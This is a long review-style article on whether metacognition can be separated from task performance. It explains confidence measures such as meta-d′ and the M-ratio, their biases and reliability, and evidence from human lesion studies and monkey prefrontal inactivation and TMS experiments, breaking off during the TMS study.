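# Can metacognition be separated from task performance?

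## How can confidence be measured apart from accuracy?

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as knowing that a forgotten name will come back or suspecting that an answer just given was wrong. The psychologist John Flavell developed the subject's modern framework in the 1970s by studying what people know about their own memory, and others have since applied it to perception and decision-making. Most laboratories study a narrow part of metacognition. They ask people to do a task and say how confident they are in each answer, then check whether people are more confident when they are right.

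Confidence generally tracks accuracy, but only loosely. In the 1880s, Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had observers rate their confidence in judgments of small differences in sensation, from 0 (no preference for either answer) to 3 (as much confidence as such sensations allow). Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, quote a slightly later summary by the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon, who wrote that the two go together on the whole, but "the degree of confidence is not a reliable index of accuracy."

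Doing a task and knowing how well one did it may be separate abilities. If they are, an injury or a drug might damage one and leave the other intact, a pattern that psychologists call a dissociation. To find a dissociation, a researcher needs a measure of each ability that doesn't change when only the other ability does. Accuracy is easy to score, but it is much harder to build a measure of self-knowledge that accuracy doesn't affect, because people who are good at a task also find it easier to tell when they have made a mistake.

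### Two people with the same score

Researchers call the task the first-order, or type 1, task. A typical example is saying which of two circles holds more dots. A confidence judgment, the type 2 part, is a person's rating of how likely their answer is to be right. People can give these judgments before a task (will I remember this word tomorrow?) or after it, and most experiments on separability use judgments made afterward. Some experimenters ask people to bet on their answers instead of rating their confidence, to give them a reason to be candid.

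Whatever the format, each trial has to yield both an answer and a judgment about that answer. Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, point out that a popular design in animal research doesn't yield both. The animal can either do the trial or opt out for a smaller, safer reward. Dolphins, pigeons and monkeys all opt out sensibly, but an animal that opts out gives no answer to score, and one that does the trial gives no separate judgment about its answer.

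Suppose Ann and Ben each answer 100 two-choice questions. Both get 75 right, and both mark 65 of their answers "confident" and the other 35 "unsure".

| | Right, confident | Right, unsure | Wrong, confident | Wrong, unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Ben | 49 | 26 | 16 | 9 |

Ann and Ben have the same accuracy and the same metacognitive bias, which is the tendency to give high or low confidence overall, regardless of accuracy. But Ann's confidence marks are much better at separating her right answers from her wrong ones. She is right 92% of the time when she is confident and 43% of the time when she is unsure, while Ben is right about three times in four either way. Ben's marks would therefore be almost no help to a teammate deciding which answers to double-check, while Ann's would be useful.

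Ann and Ben differ in metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates a person's correct answers from their errors. The type 2 hit rate is the share of correct answers that a person marks confident, which is 0.80 for Ann (60 out of 75) and 0.65 for Ben (49 out of 75). The type 2 false alarm rate is the share of errors marked confident, which is 0.20 for Ann (5 out of 25) and 0.64 for Ben (16 out of 25). The more the hit rate exceeds the false alarm rate, the greater the sensitivity.

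A single overall self-assessment cannot distinguish bias from low sensitivity. Someone who rates their memory 8 out of 10 and then does badly on a test may be reluctant to admit weakness, which is bias, or may be unable to tell remembered from misremembered items, which is low sensitivity. Fleming and Lau raise this problem with clinical questionnaires and with Justin Kruger and David Dunning's well-known finding that the worst performers overrate themselves the most.

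When people state confidence as a probability, the correct level of confidence is the proportion of answers they get right, so researchers can measure bias against it. A well-calibrated person gets 80% of answers right when she is "80% sure" of them. Someone can have good calibration without good sensitivity, or the reverse. Fleming and Lau imagine a person who gets only 60% of answers correct, but gives every correct answer a 90% chance of being right and every error an 80% chance. She is badly overconfident, yet her ratings perfectly separate her correct answers from her errors.

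The Brier score, a measure used in forecasting, can also be broken into terms that help separate confidence from accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of being correct and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. This average equals the variance of the outcomes, plus miscalibration, minus resolution, which is how much the proportion of correct answers varies across confidence ratings. The variance depends only on accuracy and is largest when half the answers are wrong, so the overall score still depends partly on performance.

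The older measures in psychology are correlations. One, phi, is the ordinary correlation between being right (1 or 0) and being confident (1 or 0). It is 0.54 for Ann and 0.01 for Ben, which seems a fair summary of those two, but phi can mislead when people differ in how freely they call themselves confident. Someone who marks almost every answer "unsure" will get a low phi even if the few answers they mark "confident" are all correct. Gamma, a rank correlation that memory researchers long preferred, has a similar weakness. To remove this weakness, psychologists borrowed a theory built to solve the same kind of problem in measuring task performance.

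### Signal detection theory, from d′ to the M-ratio

Signal detection theory describes how an observer makes decisions from noisy evidence. In the dot task, we can treat the evidence from each display as a single number, the observer's impression of how many more dots the right circle holds than the left. Because perception is noisy, the same display produces a somewhat different number each time. Over many trials, the numbers from displays with more dots on the right form a bell curve centred above zero, and those from displays with more on the left form one centred below it. The standard model gives the two curves the same width. They overlap, so some displays with more dots on the right produce evidence that favours the left.

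The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the observer can only guess. As d′ grows, the curves overlap less and fewer errors are unavoidable.

The observer still needs a rule for turning evidence into an answer. In the theory this is a cut-off, the decision criterion: above it the observer answers "right", below it "left". Somebody who likes answering "right" has a criterion shifted towards the left-hand curve. To recover both quantities from behaviour, take the share of right-hand displays that the observer calls "right" (the hit rate, H) and the share of left-hand displays that the observer also calls "right" (the false alarm rate, F). Then

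d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With no preference for either side, 75% accuracy means H = 0.75 and F = 0.25, and d′ is 1.35. Another observer with the same eyes but a strong liking for "right" might have H at about 0.95 and F at about 0.63. Accuracy falls to 66%, while d′ is still 1.35. This is what d′ is for: it separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how they prefer to answer.

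Confidence ratings depend on a further set of cut-offs. The observer reports high confidence when the evidence falls far from the decision criterion on either side, and low confidence when it falls close. A four-point scale needs three confidence criteria on each side. Moving them all closer to the decision criterion makes the observer more confident about everything without changing the evidence, which is a shift in metacognitive bias.

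The correlation between confidence and accuracy, phi, can change substantially with an observer's confidence criteria, even when the observer's knowledge stays the same. For an observer with a d′ of 1.35 and perfect knowledge of the evidence, phi is 0.27 if the criteria are loose enough for 65 of 100 answers to count as confident. If the same observer reports confidence in only the surest three or four answers, phi falls to 0.10.

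Several researchers applied the d′ formula a second time, to the type 2 hit and false alarm rates. Used this way, the formula assumes that the evidence behind correct answers and the evidence behind errors form two bell curves of equal width. That is mathematically impossible if the first-order curves have that shape. Fleming and Lau cite simulations in which this "type 2 d′" shifts with metacognitive bias, the influence researchers had hoped to remove.

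A safer method makes no assumption about shape. On the four-point scale, researchers first count ratings of 2, 3 and 4 as confident, then only 3 and 4, then only 4. Each cutoff gives a pair of type 2 hit and false alarm rates, which they plot as a point with false alarms on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical axis. Joining the points gives the type 2 receiver operating characteristic (type 2 ROC) curve. The area under it runs from 0.5, where confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, to 1, where it separates them perfectly. Ann and Ben used only two confidence levels, so each has a single point. Joining that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners with straight lines gives areas of 0.80 for Ann and 0.51 for Ben.

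In theory, the area under the curve controls for bias, but it does not control for accuracy. Someone whose d′ is 0 gets half their answers right by luck, and because a lucky guess feels no different from an unlucky one, they could not tell the two apart however good their self-knowledge. As d′ rises, correct answers come increasingly from strong evidence and errors from weak evidence, so a person with the same capacity for self-observation can distinguish them more easily. A change in task performance will therefore change the area even if metacognitive ability stays the same, and a researcher who saw both fall after a brain injury could not say whether metacognition had suffered.

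Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau used this dependence to solve the problem. Under signal detection theory, a person's d′ and decision criterion determine the type 2 ROC they would have if their confidence used all the evidence behind their answers. Each value of d′ has its own curve, and the curves do not cross. One can therefore find the ideal curve that matches the person's actual confidence ratings and read off its d′. This value, called meta-d′, is the d′ that would produce the observed ratings if no information were lost.

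Because meta-d′ and d′ have the same units, they can be compared as a ratio. This ratio, meta-d′/d′ or the M-ratio, is the usual measure of metacognitive efficiency, which means metacognitive sensitivity relative to task performance. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings are as informative as the evidence for the choice allows. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as 70% efficiency, with 30% of the evidence behind the decision lost by the time of the confidence judgment. A ratio of 0 means that confidence is unrelated to accuracy. A ratio above 1 means that the ratings are more informative than the evidence for the choice should allow, which can happen if people get more information after answering, such as when they notice that they pressed the wrong key.

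If neither Ann nor Ben favours one of the two answers, both have a d′ of 1.35. An ideal observer with that d′ who marked 65 answers as confident would be right on about 54 of them and wrong on about 11. Ben was right on 49 of his confident answers and wrong on 16, which gives him a meta-d′ of roughly 0.07 and an M-ratio of about 0.05. Ann was right on 60 and wrong on 5, which gives her a meta-d′ of 2.7 and an M-ratio of about 2. Her ratio is suspiciously high, so either she learned something after answering or some assumption of the model is wrong for her questions.

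By the same calculation, an observer with an M-ratio of 0.7 would mark between 52 and 53 correct answers and about 12 errors. The difference between perfect efficiency and a 30% loss is less than two marks in 65. Finer rating scales help, but a short experiment will not detect such a small difference in one person.

Meta-d′ also doesn't identify why someone's confidence tracks their accuracy poorly. They may lose evidence before judging their confidence, or they may keep the evidence but shift their standard for what counts as "confident". Either one lowers the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ in the same way. Telling them apart requires models of how confidence arises, which also bear on whether task performance and confidence depend on separate systems at all.

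### Holding accuracy still

An experimenter can try to keep accuracy constant during the task instead of correcting for it afterwards. The usual tool is a staircase, a rule that adjusts the difficulty from trial to trial. In the "two-down, one-up" version, the task gets one step harder after two correct answers in a row and one step easier after any error. If the chance of a correct answer is p, the chance of two in a row is p². The difficulty stops drifting when steps in the two directions are equally likely, which happens at p² = ½, or p ≈ 0.71. People with sharper vision get fainter stimuli, so everyone ends up near 71% correct.

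A staircase can keep accuracy steady in practice. In *Drops in confidence precede symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder*, participants played a perceptual game on their phones eight times. The staircase kept average accuracy between 71% and 73% in every session, and accuracy showed no sign of improving with practice.

Staircases also provided early evidence that sensitivity is more than a by-product of skill. On the simplest account, confidence is just the strength of the evidence behind a choice, so two people with equal accuracy should have equally informative confidence. Fleming and Dolan consider this prediction refuted because people still differ in how well they recognise their errors after a staircase has equalised their accuracy. Their inference is sound if the staircase equalises everything relevant, but a later study of the procedure found that it disturbs something else while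 equalising accuracy.

Mixing easy and hard trials distorts measures of metacognition. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) illustrates this with an extreme case. Half the stimuli are invisible, so the observer guesses and gets 50% of them right, and the other half are obvious, so the observer gets them all right. Overall accuracy is 75%, the same as with stimuli of a single medium difficulty. But with the mixed stimuli, anyone can give useful confidence ratings by marking the obvious trials confident and the invisible ones unsure.

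Of 100 such trials, the observer marks all 50 obvious ones confident and, to reach 65, adds 15 of the guesses, half of which will be right. The confident trials then include 57 or 58 correct answers and 7 or 8 errors, which gives an M-ratio of about 1.6 even though the observer has no special insight. Ann's 60 correct answers and 5 errors are close to this. If her 100 questions were a quiz in which she was sure of half the answers and had no idea about the rest, she would need only a little luck to get her ratio of 2. Ben's failure would look worse on such a quiz, because even crude self-knowledge should have served him well.

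A staircase produces a milder mixture, because it moves the difficulty up and down around its target. Rahnev and Fleming tested how much this matters by reanalyzing an experiment in which people saw two groups of striped patches, one after the other, and said which group contained a patch of higher contrast. The staircase changed that contrast in steps of 3 percentage points, and people rated their confidence from 1 to 6. For each of 31 people, they computed the M-ratio first from the single most frequent contrast, about 122 trials, and then from all 500 trials. Performance, measured by d′, did not differ between the two sets, but the M-ratio was 0.178 higher when they pooled all the contrasts, and four other measures rose too. The results were essentially the same when they drew equally large random samples from each set.

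This inflation distorts comparisons between people because its size varies from person to person. It was larger for people whose contrast had varied more (a correlation of 0.42 for the M-ratio), and people with poorer metacognition at the single contrast tended to have more variable staircases. The bias therefore raises low scores more than high ones, which makes differences harder to find. Learning and lapses of attention during the session can have the same effect even without a staircase. In a comparison of patients with healthy volunteers, the patients' attention may well be less steady, so the inflation could partly hide a true deficit.

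They advise using one fixed difficulty where possible, or analysing each difficulty level separately and averaging the results. If neither is feasible, a staircase with very small steps does less harm.

### Seventeen measures on trial

Until recently researchers mostly assumed that their measures behaved as intended. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025), the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev tested 17 of them on six large datasets from two-choice perceptual experiments in the Confidence Database, a public archive. Five were meta-d′, the area under the type 2 ROC, phi, gamma and the difference between average confidence on correct answers and on errors. Ten more came from correcting each of these for accuracy, either by dividing the observed value by the one that signal detection theory predicts or by subtracting the prediction. The other two came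 from explicit models of the noise in confidence.

His first test was whether the measures register metacognition at all. He spoiled a small share of the trials by lowering confidence by a point where the answer was correct and raising it by a point where it was wrong. A valid measure has to fall when this is done, and all 17 did. In one data set, meta-d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98 with 2% of trials spoiled, to 0.84 with 4% and to 0.72 with 6%. The drop is easier to notice with more trials. Spoiling 2% of trials lowered the average measure by about a third of its normal fluctuation when he computed it from 50 trials, and by an amount equal to its normal fluctuation when he used 400.

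He then examined what else affects these measures. The table gives his averages for six measures. The first two columns show effect sizes (Cohen's d, the change in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). The last two show reliabilities, where 1 means that people keep exactly the same ranking.

| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher overall confidence | Split-half reliability, 100 trials | Test-retest reliability, 400 trials |
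|---|---|---|---|---|
| meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Area under type 2 ROC | 2.29 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.61 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Phi | 1.34 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

The uncorrected measures cannot provide evidence for a dissociation unless accuracy is equal, because making the task easier raises all of them greatly. Subtraction corrects too much for this effect. Division nearly removes it, since the M-ratio falls only slightly as the task gets easier. *Measuring metacognitive performance*, which used data from 6,912 people in the same archive, concluded that no current measure is independent of task performance, and traced much of the remaining dependence to noise that enters between the decision and the rating.

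Because M-ratio is calculated by dividing by d′, a small error in estimating d′ can produce absurd values when d′ is close to 0. Rahnev therefore recommends tasks with a d′ above 1, which corresponds to about 69% correct. An experimenter who makes a task very hard in order to study errors will not get a usable M-ratio.

Overall confidence affects M-ratio less than accuracy does. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2021), in *Examining the robustness of the relationship between metacognitive efficiency and metacognitive bias*, isolated its effect by compressing ratings on a four-point scale to three points in two ways. One version merged ratings 1 and 2, and the other merged 3 and 4. The answers are the same in both, so d′ cannot change, but the second version looks as if it came from a more confident person. In one task, average confidence was 2.05 in the first version and 2.55 in the second. Across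 three tasks with about 350 to 490 people each, the more confident version gave the higher M-ratio, with effect sizes of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.14.

An intervention that only makes people less confident will probably also lower their M-ratio a little. Because accuracy hasn't changed, this drop would look like a dissociation between metacognition and task performance. A lower M-ratio is therefore weaker evidence of a dissociation when average confidence also falls than when it stays level.

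The M-ratio does worst on reliability. Rahnev split each person's trials into odd and even ones and compared the two halves. With 100 trials, the M-ratio's reliability was a respectable 0.85, but with 50 trials the average across all measures was only 0.42. He then compared different days, using 70 people who had each done 500 trials a day for six days. The M-ratio's test-retest reliability was 0.16 with 50 trials, 0.23 with 100, 0.29 with 200 and 0.42 with 400. Researchers commonly call anything under 0.5 poor. d′ reached 0.84 with 400 trials, and average confidence was above 0.86 however few trials he used. On this evidence, a person's usual level of confidence is a stable trait, but their efficiency, as far as anyone can measure it, changes from day to day.

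The uncorrected measures seem more stable over time, at 0.63 to 0.75. Rahnev suspects that their stability comes from task performance, which is itself stable and which they largely reflect. The good split-half figures also deserve some caution, because *Measuring metacognitive performance* found only about 0.7 for the M-ratio with 400 to 600 trials. Rahnev attributes the discrepancy to the mixture of conditions in many of the archive's experiments. The day-to-day figures come from one data set, though a smaller study of 25 people also found low values.

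Low reliability is a bigger problem for studies of individual differences than for experiments that compare the same people with and without an intervention. If efficiency in two tasks were a single ability, measured on two separate days with a reliability of 0.42 each time, the expected correlation between the tasks would be about 0.42 instead of 1. Low reliability also weakens correlations with brain structure, so failing to find one in a small sample is weak evidence that none exists. Experiments that compare people with themselves need precise measurement but not a stable ranking of individuals. Rahnev sets a minimum of 100 trials per person for these experiments and recommends at least 400 for research on individual differences.

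### What the ratio takes for granted

Meta-d′ was thought to require no theory of how confidence arises. *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence* (2026, *Psychological Methods*) tested this by simulation. In this approach, researchers generate artificial answers and ratings from a model whose true efficiency is known, vary d′, the decision criterion or the confidence criteria, and check whether the M-ratio stays at its expected value.

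Under one model, task performance and both kinds of criteria did not affect the M-ratio. In that model, the observer makes the choice from one sample of evidence, then draws a second, independent sample for the confidence judgment from a bell curve with one side cut off. Under each of five other models, performance and both kinds of criteria shifted the M-ratio at some settings. With realistic settings, taken from fits to experimental data, the unwanted correlation ranged from negligible to very large, depending on the model. A difference in M-ratio between two conditions might therefore reflect a difference in efficiency, or only a difference in accuracy or in the use of the rating scale.

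How serious this worry is depends on how people form their confidence. In a 2026 conference talk, *A Comprehensive Comparison of Static Models of Perceptual Confidence*, Manuel Rausch compared the model behind the M-ratio with ten rivals on 13 experiments. In every experiment, at least one rival fitted better, and the best model varied with the task. When people judged which display had more dots, plain signal detection theory was enough, with confidence read directly from the evidence for the choice. For faint or briefly shown patterns, the best models also based confidence on information about how visible the stimulus had been. Rausch concluded that the field's reliance on the M-ratio is misplaced.

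Rahnev knew most of these criticisms and still kept the ratio as the default. None of the other 16 measures clearly beat it in his tests, though he thinks measures from explicit models should eventually replace it. He and Rausch disagree less than it seems. Rausch shows that the ratio assumes an incorrect model of confidence, and the simulations show that an incorrect model can produce badly misleading results. In Rahnev's data from three experiments, the ratio was off by about a fifth of a standard deviation when the task got easier. An error of that size is unlikely to explain a large effect in an ordinary perceptual task, but it could explain a small one.

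Conclusions drawn from the ratio's absolute value are less secure than those drawn from differences in it. Rahnev warns against taking a value below 1 as proof that information was lost between the decision and the confidence judgment, or a value above 1 as proof that information was added, since mixed difficulty or shifting criteria can produce either value. Comparisons are safer when they involve the same people at one fixed difficulty, with equal d′ and equal average confidence. Few of the experiments on brain damage or brain stimulation meet all these conditions.

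## Does damage to the prefrontal cortex impair confidence judgments and spare performance?

People with frontal lobe injuries sometimes describe their abilities and personality quite differently from how their families describe them. Because such reports mix bias with poor insight, researchers looked for tests that score self-knowledge item by item, starting with memory. In a feeling-of-knowing test, someone who can't recall the answer to a general-knowledge question predicts whether they would recognise it in a list, then tries to pick it out.

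In one of the early studies that Fleming and Dolan review, Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire tested patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory loss that follows chronic alcohol abuse and poor nutrition. These patients recognised as many answers as people with other forms of amnesia, but were worse at predicting which ones they would recognise. A person can therefore have a bad memory and still know what is in it. Korsakoff's syndrome also shrinks the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, and later studies found that patients with frontal damage but no amnesia also made poor predictions.

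Schnyer and colleagues found that patients with damage to the lower middle part of the right frontal lobe made poor feeling-of-knowing predictions, but had normal confidence in answers they had already given. Their memory was also impaired, though not enough to explain the poor predictions. Pannu and colleagues found poor confidence judgments after the answer mainly in patients with damage to the side of the frontal lobes. Fleming and Dolan conclude that judgments about future performance probably depend on the middle of the prefrontal cortex and judgments about past performance on its sides.

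In a later study of perception, Del Cul and colleagues found that patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, the foremost part of the frontal lobe, had a higher threshold for reporting that they had seen a stimulus, even though they performed as well as healthy people on an objective test. But the higher threshold may only reflect a change in metacognitive bias.

### Seven patients with anterior prefrontal damage

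Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) ran the best-controlled patient study of metacognitive sensitivity, *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*. They compared 7 patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, 11 with damage to the temporal lobe and 19 healthy people. All the patients had brain surgery for tumours or epilepsy at least six months before the study. The researchers included the temporal lobe group to test whether any brain surgery would cause the same impairment.

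Everyone did two tasks of 200 trials each. In the first, two circles of dots appeared for 0.7 seconds, and participants said which held more. One circle always held 50 dots, and a staircase procedure adjusted the number in the other. In the second task, participants studied 50 words for 30 to 90 seconds, then chose the word they had studied from each of 50 pairs. They did this with four lists. After every answer in both tasks, they rated their confidence on a sliding scale from 1 to 6.

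| | Anterior prefrontal damage | Temporal lobe damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots: correct answers | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Dots: average difference between circles | 3.70 dots | 3.89 dots | 3.48 dots |
| Dots: average confidence | 3.91 | 3.83 | 4.15 |
| Dots: M-ratio | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Words: correct after one minute's study | 70.1% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| Words: M-ratio | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

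In the dot task, the M-ratio of the anterior prefrontal group was about half that of the healthy group. A difference this large would arise by chance in about one in a thousand such studies (p = 0.001). The patients' confidence ratings were less informative about which answers were right, but their average confidence did not differ reliably from that of the healthy group.

The results of the word task make it unlikely that the patients misunderstood the scale or moved the slider without much thought. Either problem should have made their ratings poor in both tasks, but they used the same scale for words and their M-ratio was close to 1. The difference between the healthy and anterior prefrontal groups was also reliably larger for dots than for words (p = 0.010).

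Equal accuracy in the dot task, however, does not show that the patients' perception was intact, because the staircase forces accuracy to be equal. The test of perception is how difficult a task each group could handle. The anterior prefrontal patients needed a difference of 3.70 dots and the healthy group needed 3.48, and these values did not differ reliably. But with seven patients the estimate is rough. The results are also compatible with patients needing a whole extra dot, so a modest loss of perceptual skill could have gone unnoticed.

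Such a loss probably does not explain the low M-ratio, because the ratio corrects for performance, though imperfectly. The gap between the patients and the healthy group was about 1.3 standard deviations, far larger than the errors that changes in difficulty normally cause in this measure.

A more serious concern is that the M-ratio may be hard to measure precisely under these conditions. Accuracy of 65% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8, below the minimum of 1 that Rahnev recommends. In a group of seven, one or two outliers can shift the average considerably. Fleming and colleagues also excluded one healthy volunteer whose meta-d′ for dots was negative, because their analysis used logarithms. This was unavoidable with that method, but it slightly widened the gap by removing someone with very poor metacognition from the healthy group.

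The comparison with the temporal lobe patients is fairer, since both groups had had surgery and had similar IQs, but it gave a weaker result. The p-value was 0.059 on the standard test and 0.044 on a test that uses only the rank order of the scores, so the conclusion that the site of the damage matters depends on a borderline result.

The exact site is uncertain as well. All seven patients had damage in Brodmann area 10, the anterior prefrontal cortex, but the damage extended into other prefrontal areas and, in several patients, into the white matter that connects them. A few very large lesions raised the average volume to 98 cubic centimetres, against 41 in the temporal lobe group, although the medians were close. The effect remained after adjusting for lesion volume, IQ and sex. The study supports the conclusion that damage somewhere towards the front of the frontal lobes can make confidence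 in a perceptual task much less informative without detectably impairing performance.

### Ten patients who kept their insight

Four years later, a French team reported the opposite in *Preserved metacognitive ability despite unilateral or bilateral anterior prefrontal resection* (Lemaitre, Herbet and colleagues, 2018). They studied ten people after surgery for low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour. Surgeons had removed the entire right anterior prefrontal cortex from nine of them. The tenth, known as PR, had lost the front of both frontal lobes, about 200 cubic centimetres of tissue. According to Science Trends' *Observing Mental Abilities In Patients After A Unilateral Or Bilateral Anterior Prefrontal Resection*, the patients made perceptual decisions and rated their confidence on each trial, and the match between their confidence and accuracy was normal. Their results on the other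 cognitive tests were also normal, and all ten had returned to their usual work and social life.

Lemaitre and colleagues attribute the patients' normal metacognition to the slow growth of their tumours. A low-grade glioma spreads over years, which gives other regions time to take over, whereas a stroke destroys tissue in minutes. Surgeons have removed Broca's area, long regarded as essential for speech, from patients with the same kind of tumour without lasting harm to their speech. Few people would conclude from those cases that Broca's area plays no role in other people's speech. Similarly, the normal metacognition of these ten patients is weak evidence about what the anterior prefrontal cortex does in a healthy brain.

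This explanation doesn't fully account for the disagreement, because Fleming and colleagues' patients had also had operations for tumours or epilepsy. Slow growth can explain the different results only if these patients' conditions had given the brain less time to reorganise.

Another possibility is that the two groups had lost different tissue. If the deficit in the earlier study came from damage behind area 10, or from severed white matter, a clean removal of area 10 might not cause it. PR's case counts against this idea, because the operation removed far more than area 10, on both sides, and PR still scored within the normal range. But PR is only one person, and may have declined from an unusually good starting point.

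Chance could also have produced the disagreement. If anterior prefrontal damage lowers the M-ratio by 1.3 standard deviations, as the first study suggests, a comparison of ten patients with twenty healthy people would detect the effect about nine times in ten. If the true effect is half as large, that falls to about four times in ten. Small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it, so the smaller effect is quite plausible, and the second team could easily have missed it.

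The French result mainly concerns which part of the brain metacognition depends on, and whether that can change. It shows that a person can lose the anterior prefrontal cortex and still judge their own decisions well, but it doesn't show that confidence and accuracy always rise and fall together. Still, the evidence from patients that the two can separate in perception now depends heavily on seven people, and it wouldn't be very surprising if a larger study found a smaller effect.

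### Overconfidence after stroke and in dementia

A larger patient study is less useful than its size suggests. In *Explicit and implicit monitoring in neurodegeneration and stroke*, Garcia-Cordero, Sedeño and colleagues (2019) tested 18 people with a stroke in the frontal lobe and insula (a region folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes), 21 with frontotemporal dementia, 16 with early Alzheimer's disease and 20 healthy people. Participants picked out the largest of nine circles. After some answers, they rated their confidence on a coloured slider. After others, they chose between betting on their answer and taking one point for certain. The bet won three points if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong.

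An adaptive procedure targeted 75% accuracy for everyone, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Of the three patient groups (Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and stroke), only the Alzheimer's patients were more confident on average than the healthy group, but all three bet more often. Garcia-Cordero and colleagues take this to mean that stroke and frontotemporal dementia leave explicit self-knowledge intact but damage the ability to act on it.

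Their scores, each person's average confidence and the proportion of trials on which the person bet, can't support that reading because both measure metacognitive bias. A patient whose confidence was normal on average but unrelated to accuracy would count as having intact self-knowledge.

Betting was often not clearly a mistake, because a bet pays more on average than the certain point whenever the chance of being right is above two in three. Someone who gets 75% right and always bets earns an average of 1.5 points per trial, against 1 point for always playing safe. If they have no idea which of their answers are wrong, always betting is the best they can do. The extra bets might therefore come from a loss of sensitivity, a taste for risk, or the disinhibition that is common after frontal damage. The study does show that brain disease can change how confident people are without a clear change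 in accuracy, but this dissociates bias from accuracy, not sensitivity from accuracy.

### How an animal can express confidence

In animals, unlike in patients, researchers can choose which brain area to disrupt. They can also switch the area off temporarily and compare the same animal with and without it, which avoids the problem of the brain slowly reorganising after damage. However, animals can't rate their confidence on a scale from 1 to 6.

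One way to measure an animal's confidence is to let it bet on its answers. After answering, but before learning whether it was right, the animal chooses between a high and a low bet. In the version that Medical Xpress' *Cognitive neuroscience* (2018) describes, a high bet brings a large reward after a correct answer and nothing after an error, while a low bet always brings a small reward. The high bet is worth making only if the chance of being right is greater than the small reward divided by the large one, so an animal that can tell its correct answers from its errors will bet high mostly when it is correct. Unlike the opt-out tests used with dolphins and pigeons, this design records both an answer and a confidence judgment on every trial.

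*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews simpler explanations that critics have proposed for such betting. The animal may have learned that a cue, such as its own slow response, tends to come before failure. Or it may be reacting to risk or a feeling of anxiety, without being aware that it is uncertain. The second explanation matters for theories of consciousness, but much less here. If bets follow accuracy, something in the animal is tracking its performance, and we can ask whether that tracking can fail while performance is spared. Each experiment still has to address the first explanation, because losing the use of a cue is different from losing access to one's own memory.

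### Silencing the monkey prefrontal cortex

In *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues (2017) trained two macaques to bet on their memory. A monkey saw four pictures, one after another. Later it saw a picture beside a "not seen" symbol, and had to choose the picture if it had been in the list and the symbol if it had not. Then it placed a high or low bet. The monkeys bet high more often after correct answers. When they answered correctly, they were no faster before high bets than before low ones, so they were probably not basing their bets on their own speed.

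Brain scans during the task showed two spots that were more active before high bets. A spot in area 9, on the upper part of the prefrontal cortex, was more active when the picture had been one of the first three in the list. A spot further back, in area 6, was more active when it had been the last picture the monkey saw. The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into one spot or the other on both sides of the brain, in nine sessions for each spot.

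Silencing area 9 made the monkeys' bets less informative about their memory for the earlier pictures, but not for the last picture or for new ones. Silencing area 6 made only the bets about the last picture less informative. Recognition did not change measurably in either case, and the monkeys still remembered the first and last items in a list better than those in the middle, as usual. Injecting salt water into the same spots had no effect.

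The main measure of betting was phi, which bias can distort, but meta-d′ minus d′ gave the same pattern. A general change in willingness to bet would also have affected all the pictures, whichever spot the drug silenced. The effect for the last picture (p = 0.046) was weaker than the effect for the earlier pictures (p = 0.0014) and would benefit from replication.

A second study from the same group, *Reversible Silencing of the Frontopolar Cortex Selectively Impairs Metacognitive Judgment on Non-experience* (Miyamoto, Setsuie and colleagues, 2018), found that area 10 on both sides of the brain was active when monkeys judged their confidence about items they had never seen. Silencing it selectively impaired those judgments. Subias and colleagues note that memory performance was unaffected in both experiments. There is no memory of a new picture to inspect, and Juntendo University (2018), where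 part of the team worked, suggests that knowing a picture is new takes a more thorough search of memory.

The monkeys' task differed from the one given to the patients of Fleming and colleagues, who had damage in area 10 and normal confidence judgments about words, so the two results may not conflict. Every trial in the patients' task included a word they had studied, so they could always base their confidence on how familiar it seemed. The monkeys had to be sure that something was absent from memory. In the published comparisons, no one has given that kind of test to patients with anterior prefrontal damage and scored it with the M-ratio. If such patients did show a deficit on it, that would not contradict the earlier finding about words.

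### A magnetic pulse at the right moment

Transcranial magnetic stimulation can be timed more precisely than a drug. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that disturbs activity in the cortex below. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022) applied single pulses to two macaques over area 46d, in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, just behind the regions discussed so far in patients.

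On each trial, the monkey saw two pictures. One monkey had to touch the sharper picture, and the other had to touch the blurrier one. The monkey then had to keep its hand there for an unpredictable time before any reward came, but it could give up at any point and start a new trial. The researchers measured confidence by how long the monkey was willing to wait. The pulse came either 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared, while the monkey was still deciding, or 100 milliseconds after its choice, while it was waiting. On other days the monkeys received sham stimulation.

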